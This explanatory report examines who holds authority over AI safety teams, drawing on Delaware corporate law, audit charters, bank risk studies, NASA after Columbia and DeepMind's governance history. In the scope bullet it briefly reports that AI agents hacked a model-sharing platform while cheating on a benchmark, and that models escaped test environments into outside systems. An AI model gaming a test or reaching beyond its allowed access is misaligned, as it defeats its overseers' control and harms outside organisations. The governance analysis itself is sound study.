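# Who can overrule whom: the written and unwritten authority of AI safety teams over company leaders and parent companies

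## What a safety team's charter settles

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to judge whether a model is safe to train, use inside the company or release to the public. Some work in research teams, some sit on committees of senior staff, and some are on the board of directors. They can disagree with the company's executives or with a parent company that owns or controls it. Who prevails depends partly on money and personality, and partly on who has the authority to decide. That authority may come from a law, a contract, a board resolution, a published policy or sometimes just an informal promise.

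A safety team's charter is the document, whatever its title, that sets out the team's purpose, powers, membership and reporting line. The reporting line is the person or body that the team answers to and that sets its budget and pay and chooses its leaders. Many safety teams have worked without a charter, and a charter can leave the most important points undecided.

### The chain of authority

*Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the textbook pattern of company authority as a triangle with shareholders at the base. In this pattern, the shareholders choose the board, and the board appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the officers' work. The chief executive and other managers then create and staff the teams. A safety team is usually at the end of this chain of appointments, and the executive who set it up can reorganise it.

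The law of Delaware, a leading state for incorporation in the United States, follows the same pattern. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls it a cardinal precept of Delaware law that shareholders do not manage the company. Some major transactions need shareholders' consent as well as the board's, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*. Business decisions generally belong to the board, and releasing a product is normally one of them.

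A board can delegate its powers to a committee, but under the statute only directors can sit on such a committee. A safety committee of directors can therefore hold the board's own power to stop a launch, and the chief executive cannot dissolve it. A committee of employees, however senior, gets its authority from an executive or from the board, and whoever granted it can ordinarily withdraw it.

Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. So a parent company that owns all the shares can replace a subsidiary's board that defies it, and the new board can replace the chief executive. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause. A company's certificate of incorporation can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors,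 and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. A subsidiary needs an arrangement like this, a contract or a law to be able to refuse its owner.

When a nonprofit controls a company, final authority rests with a body that has no shareholders. Delaware nonprofits are "nonstock" corporations, which have members instead of stockholders. If a nonprofit's documents don't define membership, its members under the Delaware Code are whoever may vote for the governing body. A majority of that governing body can amend the nonprofit's certificate without the members' approval, unless the certificate requires it. Such a board can dismiss the directors of a company whose votes it controls, and no investor can vote the board out. But it needs staff, money and information to use that power, and the company may be its main source of all three.

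### Which document holds the power

Lawyers often use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation, which founders file with the state to create a company. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* describes it as the corporation's basic governing document and says it can limit the board's discretion. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, changing it takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, plus a separate vote by any class of shares whose special rights the change would harm. If the certificate requires a larger majority for some action, only that larger majority can remove the requirement.

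Companies also use the word "charter" for a statement of principles, such as the OpenAI Charter of 2018. These statements can shape what employees expect and what critics hold against a company, but they do not by themselves give anyone a vote. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that principles are necessarily vague, and that a body interpreting them will do more good if its interpretation is binding and the principles are public.

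A safety body's charter is a set of terms of reference, like the charters under which internal audit departments work. It can sit in the bylaws (the company's internal rules), a board resolution, a contract or a policy that an executive signed, and where it sits affects how long the charter will last.

A lawsuit over the investment bank Moelis & Company concerned that choice. The company had signed an agreement that gave its founder and controlling stockholder rights over matters that normally belong to the board. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down several of these rights because they were in a contract, and Section 141(a) reserves such authority to the board unless the certificate provides otherwise. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him on January 20, 2026, because the plaintiff had waited nine years to sue, and it did not rule on whether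 the agreement had been valid. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court treated the provisions as voidable rather than void, since they would have been lawful in the certificate, and so the delay defeated the claim.

Delaware's legislature had meanwhile settled much of the question for later agreements. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company grant such rights by contract with its stockholders if it could have put them in its certificate, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. An investor or parent company can therefore hold a contractual veto over a board's decisions. A team of employees is not a stockholder, and its powers will usually rest on a resolution or policy that the people above it can withdraw.

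### Advice, approval and dismissal

A safety team with an advisory role has the right to be heard before a decision but cannot stop it. With an approval right, an action may not go ahead until the team consents, so the team can block it even when it fails to persuade the decision-makers.

Advisers do have some leverage that doesn't depend on the law. They can publish their view or resign, and employees can threaten to leave with them. Schuett and colleagues recount that in 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. But advisers can resign only once, and the company then loses the people who objected.

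An approval right is weaker than it sounds when its holder works for the company. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding. An external body can bind a company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability under that contract. In practice, a staff team's approval right is a standing instruction to everyone else not to ship without the team's signature. It works as long as the board and the chief executive hold themselves to it.

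The board holds the power to dismiss executives, which reaches further than either of the other powers because a board that can replace the chief executive can in principle get any decision it wants. But dismissing an executive doesn't by itself stop a launch, and directors will hesitate to do it over one disputed test result. They also have to know that there is a dispute. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for their information, as Schuett and colleagues point out. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so a board that hears only from the chief executive may be in no legal trouble even if it never learns that its safety team objected.

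### Questions to put to any charter

Most disputes between safety bodies and executives are about a few points that a charter can settle in advance.

- **Scope.** Does the body judge only public releases, or also training and internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of a model? Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and how Anthropic's Claude models got from test environments into outside organisations' systems. These were internal tests. A body with power over launches alone would have had nothing to approve.
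- **Decision right.** Can the body advise, withhold approval, or order a halt on its own initiative?
- **Appeal.** Who can overturn the decision, and by what vote? Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the board of directors override an ethics body only with the same majority that the body itself had. An appeal can also hollow out a veto. In *Wagner v. BRP*, a 2024 case in the Delaware Courts, a founder held a right to pre-approve significant transactions. After the lawsuit began he bound himself to consent whenever the members of a board committee found the action to be in the company's best interests, which left the last word with them.
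- **Default.** What happens if nobody decides, or if the evidence is unclear? *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any member of staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, with more senior sign-off for each longer pause. Training would resume only after the technical team had shown the board a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk is tolerable. Defaults can run the other way too. The safety framework of the technology company G42, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, presumes that a model is below the danger threshold if it does worse on relevant benchmarks than an outside model already known to be below it.
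- **Access to information.** What can the body see, and whom can it question? In November 2026 OpenAI promised outside assessors model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Yet none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, a critic told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and one assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach it without pre-approval. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.
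- **Appointment and removal.** Who picks the members, and on what grounds can they lose their seats? Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason for removal, and would rule out removing anyone for the substance of a decision.
- **Budget and compute.** A company that pays a body directly can use the money as leverage. Meta reduces that problem for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, by funding a trust several years in advance. A team that tests AI models also needs computing power, and whoever allocates the chips controls how soon it can report.
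- **Power to amend.** Who can rewrite the answers to all of the above? If the chief executive can do it alone, the other protections last as long as the chief executive's patience.

### Five days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, its safety team reports that the model may have crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. Two tests came out above the threshold and three below it, and the team wants ten more days. The chief executive has booked the launch event, and a competitor is expected to ship the same week.

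Under a purely advisory charter, the team must give the chief executive a written assessment before any release. If it does so on Wednesday, the chief executive can read it, hear from the head of product that the two bad tests were noisy, and launch on Monday without breaching the charter. Suppose the charter had one more sentence, requiring a chief executive who intends to release against the team's advice to send the board that advice, with reasons for rejecting it, at least 48 hours beforehand. The team would still have no veto, but some chief executives would delay the launch by ten days rather than write to the board. If the chief executive did write, the directors would know about the disagreement by Saturday and could postpone the launch themselves.

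When a charter gives the safety team a right to approve launches and lets the chief executive appeal to the board, the outcome can depend on what happens if the board doesn't rule in time. Suppose the team declines to sign on Wednesday, the chief executive appeals on Thursday, and by Monday the board has not ruled because several directors are travelling. If the charter holds the model back until the board decides, the launch slips. If it treats approval as given unless the board upholds the objection within 72 hours, the launch goes ahead despite the team's formal veto. If only the chief executive may put papers before the board, the directors will also read the team's findings in the words of the person appealing against them. And a chief executive who controls the team's reporting line can avoid the appeal altogether by appointing a new head of safety on Thursday and asking again.

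Without written rules, nobody has to answer a safety team's warning, and the launch goes ahead on schedule by default. A cautious chief executive can still call it off, but the staff cannot tell whether they may go to a director or show the results to an outside expert. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe similar uncertainty in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote in October 2026 after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. Their dispute concerned a data leak, access to an executive's email and contacts with outside organisations rather than a launch, and the letter gives only their side. They write that during one investigation internal policies "were being developed in real time", and that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. They asked for clear rules on working with outsiders, so that colleagues would not have to guess.

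A safety team's veto is weaker if silence counts as consent, and an advisory team can have more influence than its title suggests if someone has to take its advice to the board. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, relies on reporting to the board. Companies are to have an internal team oversee their safety controls, arrange outside assessments, and have an independent board committee receive reports from both, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The commitments are voluntary, and none of the four that the Center lists includes a power to stop a release.

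### Separate authority or a single decision-maker

People who want strong charters argue that commercial pressure can push a company to cut corners, and that those who gain by shipping will tend to interpret ambiguous tests generously, even in good faith. A body outside their control can keep to the less favorable interpretation. Schuett and colleagues add that people inside the company find it hard to play an adversarial role, partly because they have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

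The opposing view is that safety comes from the people who build the system, and that one person should answer for the result. Elon Musk put it bluntly in early 2026, after press reports that his company xAI had lost its safety staff. He said "everyone's job is safety", and that it should not be a "fake department with no power" that exists to calm outsiders. Despite the tone, the view has some merit. Engineers who know that a separate body will check the model may check less carefully themselves, a risk that Schuett and colleagues also raise. Outsiders are slow to learn how a company really works. And if a committee and a chief executive can block each other, they can also blame each other after an accident. Graders of safety frameworks look for a named owner of every major risk for a similar reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives G42 90% for its management-level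 risk committee but zero for risk owners, because G42's framework does not mention any.

The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that safety should be everyone's job, but argues that companies still need a dedicated safety team. Security and quality are everyone's job too, he says, and companies still employ specialists in them. He also disputes Musk's claim that Tesla and SpaceX manage without safety teams, pointing to Tesla's environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX's flight safety team.

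Both camps can accept safety specialists who work closely with the engineers. They disagree about what should happen when the specialists say no and the executive still wants to go ahead. Musk's complaint about a department with no power is at least as much an argument against a team that can only advise as against having a team at all, and one remedy is to give the team some power. The objection about knowledge is harder to answer, because a separate team that has a veto but knows too little about the work may block safe launches and approve a dangerous one.

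## Independent control functions in audit, banking and spaceflight

Banks, large companies and space agencies had to decide how much authority to give their internal critics long before AI developers did. Many have control functions, which are units such as risk management or internal audit that check the work of the people running the business. Rules on who appoints, pays and dismisses the people in these units have been in use for decades, and researchers have compared how banks with stronger and weaker control functions fared in a crisis.

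### The three lines model

Companies commonly divide this work according to the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, which published the latest version on July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the roles. Managers and operating staff are the first line and own the risks of their daily work. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line and advise, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal auditors are the third line. They examine whether everyone else's controls work, and they take no management decisions.

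In an AI company, the engineers who train a model would be in the first line, and a safety team that tests it and argues about the launch would be in the second. An internal auditor would ask whether the safety team ran the tests it promised and whether the board saw the results.

In this scheme, nobody has a veto just because of the line they belong to. The risk specialists support management, which can normally overrule them, and the auditors have no decision-making authority. The auditors' influence comes from their access to the board. IIA UK's *The three lines of defence* describes an older version of the model, in which the board or its audit committee sets the auditors' tasks and receives their reports.

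Keeping the roles apart is difficult in practice. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a chief auditor who takes on some of the risk specialists' work needs safeguards for the auditors' independence, because the auditors could otherwise be auditing their own work. An AI safety team that designs a safeguard and then certifies that it works has the same problem.

### What goes into an audit charter

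Internal auditors work under a charter whose standard contents cover several points that safety teams' charters can leave open. Under the IIA's 2017 standards, which IIA UK reproduces, the charter defines the auditors' purpose, authority and responsibility, sets out the chief auditor's reporting relationship with the board, and authorises access to records, people and property. The board must give the charter final approval.

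The IIA replaced those standards with a new set that took effect in January 2025, but the main protections remain. Open Exam Prep's *The Standards Framework and the Internal Audit Charter* explains that the chief auditor drafts the charter and discusses it with senior management and the board, and the board approves it. Management and the board must help the auditors get unrestricted access to data, records and staff, according to a table of duties published by Medway Council, an English local authority. The charter must include any part of the auditors' mandate that the law prescribes, according to the text that the Port of Los Angeles reprints.

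The new standards also require the board to authorise the chief auditor's appointment and removal. A chief executive who dislikes an audit finding therefore can't install a more agreeable auditor without the board's approval, as the chief executive in the earlier launch example could do with the head of safety. Some bank regulators extend this protection to risk managers. In Switzerland, according to KPMG, a bank's governing body appoints and removes both the head of internal audit and the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the bank.

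The IIA's standards are professional rules, however, and many companies have no legal duty to employ internal auditors. A board can also be less independent of the chief executive than it looks on an organisation chart. In 2006, the chief executive also chaired the board at 42 of the 55 American banks with data on this in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012).

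### Evidence from banks

Aebi and his co-authors mainly wanted to know whether banks did better in the financial crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board. They compared 2006 governance data for 372 American banks with stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in the sample lost 38%. They could study the reporting line at only 85 banks, mostly large ones, because smaller banks did not disclose enough. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 fell into neither group and served as the comparison.

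After controlling for size, capital, lending and other features of governance, the seven banks returned about 24 percentage points more than the comparison group, and the six banks with a reporting line to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Both differences were statistically significant, and the differences in return on equity were in the same direction.

These effects are enormous, but they rest on thirteen banks, and a few unusual cases could account for much of them. The crisis can't have caused the reporting lines, since the researchers measured those beforehand. But a cautious board might both avoid risky mortgages and want to hear from its risk officer directly. To test whether the reporting line itself affected returns, the researchers would have needed an instrument, something that changed the reporting line without affecting returns in any other way. They say that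 no valid one exists, so the study shows only an association.

A seat for the risk officer on the executive board had no measurable effect on a bank's stock returns. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. Aebi and colleagues' figures suggest it took about seven meetings a year to make up the difference, and the average committee met four times. They also warn that a powerful risk officer may cost a bank some profit in good years, which could be hard to explain to shareholders whose other bank stocks are doing well.

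Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013, followed 72 large American bank holding companies from the mid-1990s to 2010. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management with an index built from six items:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
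- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The list doesn't include the reporting line, so the study can't confirm or refute what Aebi and colleagues found about it. The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's stock over its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which had a mean of 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, or roughly 0.6 of a percentage point. A comparison across banks gave a smaller figure, 5.4%. In the crisis years, banks whose pre-crisis index was one standard deviation higher had about 11% less tail risk. The study also reports much larger differences in profits, but it advises great caution about the size of the crisis-year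 effects.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried harder than Aebi and colleagues to establish a cause. Their instrument for each bank's score was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and the results held up. But banks of similar size may also be alike in other ways, and over the long sample period the instrument was slightly weaker than econometricians usually like. Ellul and Yerramilli think both that risk managers restrain traders and that banks change their appetite for risk and their controls together, and they say it is very difficult to separate the two effects.

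Another finding adds to the doubt. The banks with the worst trading days in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they strengthened it no faster than the rest. This would make sense if aggressive banks prefer weak risk officers. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so having one was not enough to keep a bank out of trouble.

The causal evidence is better for an approval right. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval whenever an applicant's data fell on the risky side of a cut-off. Applications just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, and the bank moved the cut-off during the study, which gave Berg a second comparison. Risk managers' involvement reduced defaults by more than half. Berg explained in a 2014 draft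 that banks tend to reward loan officers for volume and make risk managers answer for risk, so that each side argues its own case.

In slides for a talk in Chicago that year, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's process for naming saints. The advocate knew no more than the candidate's supporters and rarely got anyone rejected, but his presence changed how the supporters prepared their case. That would be encouraging for AI safety teams, whose vetoes might have most of their effect without being used. But this was one European bank that made thousands of similar loans and learned within a few years which had gone bad. AI companies release far fewer models, and they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which approvals were mistakes.

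A direct line to the board can also be uncomfortable for the person who uses it. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than when they reported it to management. Someone who bypasses the chief executive usually still has to work with them afterwards, which is a reason to combine the reporting line with protection against dismissal.

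### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers who worried about the damage asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report of August 2003, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its cost and schedule, but they also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. The safety staff depended on the programme for funding. During the flight, engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

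The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

NASA first gave this technical authority to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and health specialists. Under the agency's programme management rules, the Administrator, NASA's head, delegates the authority through senior officials in each specialty to named people who work with each project but don't depend on it for funding. The project manager still runs the project, but a decision to accept a significant safety risk needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority.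 If lives are at stake, the people taking the risk must also consent.

Team members who disagree with a decision can go along with it or file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager then write up the dispute together, including the facts they agree on and what each side recommends, and take it to the next level of management. If the dissenter is still unsatisfied, the appeal can go as far as the Administrator. The manager may proceed in the meantime, but has to tell the level above. The joint document prevents the problem in the earlier launch example, where directors read the safety team's findings only in the chief executive's words.

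In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, voted against launching because more foam might come off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that damage would endanger the shuttle more than the crew, who could take shelter on the International Space Station. The shuttle flew on July 4 and returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence that the risk was acceptable. The new system ensured that the objection reached the person who could stop the launch, and that he had to overrule it openly.

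### Schuett's proposals for AI developers

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, who also led the paper on AI ethics boards discussed above, argues for borrowing these arrangements and suggests how AI companies could assign the three roles. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of what they build, risk and compliance specialists would support and challenge them, and internal auditors would report to the board. He expects this to expose ineffective practices and risks that nobody is covering, and to let directors oversee management without relying only on what management tells them.

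His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) makes the case for auditors in more detail. He argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and that developers did not seem to follow the risk governance practices that are normal in other industries. Auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company was managing them. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows things down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that its success depends on whether particular people can recognise bad practices. He thinks developers should still take this step because it is an obvious one, even if it proves insufficient.

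Internal auditors report on decisions, whereas an ethics board can have the right to approve them. "How to Design an AI Ethics Board", by Schuett and co-authors, sets out five choices for a company that wants such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, way of making decisions and resources. A company could have both bodies, and its auditors could then check whether executives had obeyed the ethics board.

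*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) uses the same division of roles, with risk owners, independent challenge and internal audit. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers divide responsibilities in a similar way.

### Auditing without settled standards

The analogy with audit is weakest when it comes to the rules an auditor would apply. An auditor typically compares what a company did with what a rule required. Accountants have detailed rules about when a company may count a sale as revenue, but AI safety has few rules of that kind. In the earlier example, two tests put a model above the threshold for help with biological weapons and three put it below. An auditor would have no generally accepted standard for weighing those results. The threshold comes from the company's safety framework, which the company can rewrite.

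An auditor can still check whether the company ran every test its framework promised, and ran them on the version it released. The auditor can also check whether anyone softened the results before they reached the board, and whether the person who signed an exception had the authority to do so. These are ordinary audit questions, and answering them takes some technical knowledge but no settled science of AI risk. However, a company that follows a lax framework perfectly could receive a clean report, and directors might take that report to mean that the model is safe.

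Settled standards also guarantee less than the comparison implies. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to strike the orbiter. But foam came off on flight after flight, the shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. NASA had a clear rule, but the people who could grant exceptions to it also had to keep to a launch schedule. The investigators recommended giving that power to someone else. An AI company can do the same now, while researchers are still arguing about the tests, by letting only people who are not responsible for the launch date grant exceptions to its safety framework.

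NASA's arrangement also partly addresses the complaint that separate safety teams know too little about the work. Its technical authorities are engineers and other specialists who work alongside the project, and their independence comes from who pays them and who can overrule them. An AI developer could likewise have its safety specialists work alongside the people training the model, with the board setting the specialists' budget.

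## DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control, 2014–2021

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. They wanted Google's money and computing power, but also a say in what Google could do with their most powerful technology. Over the next seven years they tried a contract, a safety board and a new corporate structure. Their health business also had a panel of outside reviewers, which published its terms. The contract is secret, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists citing anonymous sources.

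### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a person familiar with the transaction cited in a 2019 profile in *1843*, The Economist's magazine. According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an Ethics Board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might create, meaning a system that could handle any task a human can.

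Other accounts of the sale describe weaker terms. Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?* lists two conditions DeepMind insisted on: an ethics and safety board to oversee its work and a ban on military or intelligence uses. A board that oversees a laboratory may only advise it. Sole control of a technology would give a board more than an approval right, because it could decide how to use the system as well as refuse to let Google use it.

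The person who spoke to *1843* said the Ethics Board was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. That is one anonymous person's opinion of a contract that outsiders can't read, and there is reason to doubt it. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract. Google could ordinarily appoint new DeepMind directors, who might agree to change the contract or decline to sue over it. The founders would then have needed their own rights under the contract, or an outside body with the power to enforce it.

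The AGI clause would also apply only if DeepMind built AGI, and Futurism noted that some of the magazine's anonymous sources doubted it ever would. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so the clause would be of little use in a dispute unless the contract said who decides whether a system qualifies. The clause as reported gave the board no control over the work DeepMind was doing for Google in the meantime, such as saving energy in data centres and extending the battery life of Android phones, because none of it was AGI.

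Nobody outside the companies knew who was on the Ethics Board. 9to5Google reported a rumour that it included all three founders. If so, the agreement would have protected DeepMind's work from Google but done less to protect anyone from the founders' mistakes. The founders would have been judging their own invention, like the auditors in the previous section who end up auditing their own work.

### The safety board's meeting at SpaceX

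DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, which set out to build the same kind of technology as DeepMind, and a competitor's founder could hardly keep reviewing DeepMind's plans. The board had no successor. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on DeepMind covers this period, and the magazine *Colossus* published an excerpt.

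Expert outsiders often have conflicts of interest. In 2015 few people knew enough about advanced AI to question DeepMind's founders closely, and those who did were likely to be investing in it or building it themselves. A safety board's charter can address this by requiring members to declare their interests, excluding them from some discussions and specifying who fills an empty seat. It can also let any member call a meeting. Otherwise, the company can in effect end the board by not arranging the next meeting.

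The 2015 meeting also makes the 2019 account of the Ethics Board harder to believe. If this was the board meant to control AGI, it had little practice. A board needs regular briefings to notice when a system is nearing the threshold, and staff who can tell its members when the company describes a system incorrectly.

### Project Mario

In talks codenamed Project Mario, the founders also negotiated with Google over who would govern DeepMind as a whole. One plan would have given DeepMind a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three independent members.

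A majority on the nine-member board would have taken five votes, so if DeepMind's three members and Alphabet's three each voted as a bloc, either side would have needed two of the three independents to win. As the owner, Alphabet could normally insist on putting a new DeepMind model into a Google product even if DeepMind's members thought it unsafe. Under the plan, it would have had to persuade two independents, and so would DeepMind's founders if they wanted to release something that Alphabet thought reckless. This was a better design than an Ethics Board of founders because the independents could check both sides.

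Alphabet's control of the board would have depended largely on who chose the independent directors. If Alphabet appointed them, it would in effect have had six seats. If the sitting board elected them, the first three would have been especially important because they would have helped choose their successors. DeepMind would also have needed a contract or a provision in its own constitution to stop Alphabet from using its power as owner to replace the directors.

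Even a board that could vote down Alphabet's plans would still have had to ask Alphabet for the next year's computing budget. Alphabet could have reduced that pressure by providing funding in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, but training AI models costs far more than reviewing Facebook posts.

The nine-member board remained a proposal and gave nobody an enforceable right. DeepMind's managers were still asking for more independence in 2021.

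### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

The arrangement at DeepMind Health was much better documented. The unit opened in February 2016 and worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product was Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses about patients with acute kidney injury. Streams contained no AI at the time and displayed alerts from a standard NHS algorithm. The unit was also researching how to use AI to read eye scans and plan radiotherapy.

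The work was sensitive because a company owned by Google's parent was handling patients' records. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind data on 1.6 million patients without their consent, according to Medical Device Network. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law when it supplied patient details to test the app.

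DeepMind announced a panel of nine unpaid Independent Reviewers when it launched its health unit. Suleyman chose mostly people he had never met, and wrote that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its terms in its first annual report. The reviewers had almost unrestricted access to the unit's work and could talk to the press whenever they liked. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had taken some persuading. They elected their own chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, set their own agenda, and were obliged only to publish a report every year.

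DeepMind gave the reviewers £50,000 a year, which they could spend without approval on a secretariat and any experts they chose. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind paid the difference. By then several reviewers could no longer afford to do so much unpaid work, and DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year. Quartz noted that non-executive directors of NHS bodies receive the same amount.

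The reviewers used their freedom to commission a legal opinion on the Royal Free project, a security test of DeepMind's systems and a study of how easy Streams was to use. The study found that clinicians couldn't work the screen in surgical gloves. DeepMind fixed, or planned to fix, the minor security flaws the reviewers reported. The reviewers also asked DeepMind to publish all future contracts with public bodies. By the following year, its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil were on its website, with some passages blacked out.

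But the panel could only advise, and its influence depended on publicity. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, welcomed the scrutiny and said the reviewers had had full access. However, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, relying on The Wall Street Journal, says that some panel members questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations, and doubted that DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

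Much of the second annual report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) concerns how far the unit could resist if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law and the hospital contracts would still apply, but many of DeepMind's promises went beyond both. The reviewers urged the company to entrench the unit's separation from Alphabet and to find ways to keep its public commitments in force despite a change of leaders or a decision by its owners.

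DeepMind Health's promise to keep patient data separate from Google was unclear. Its website said that the data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its mammography project was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers saw a good security reason for this and did not accuse DeepMind of breaking its word, but they asked it to explain in simple language what it had promised.

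Dominic King, who ran DeepMind Health, replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He promised to share ideas about the business model later and to clarify the binding legal terms of the hospital partnerships, although the reviewers had asked about commitments that were not legally binding. He did not address their call for a firmer separation from Alphabet.

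In the same year DeepMind gained a little more control over the panel. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision on each appointment. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Neither rule is unreasonable, and advance notice lets a company correct factual errors, but a DeepMind executive could now reject a candidate the panel wanted.

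The question about Alphabet became a practical one on November 13, 2018, five months after the second report, when *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The post called the move a major milestone and said that the hospitals would keep strict control of patient data, but it did not mention the reviewers.

Research Professional News reported that moving DeepMind's health unit to Google would end the unit's independent review panel. A DeepMind spokesperson quoted by MacSurfer said the panel had overseen a British entity and was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort. Accounts differ on when the panel ended. Medical Device Network says Google dissolved it when the move was announced, while Engadget reported in April 2019 that Google had considered restructuring it before deciding to disband it. The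 transfer was complete by September 2019. Medical Device Network found no plans for a similar panel, or for Google to keep publishing its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

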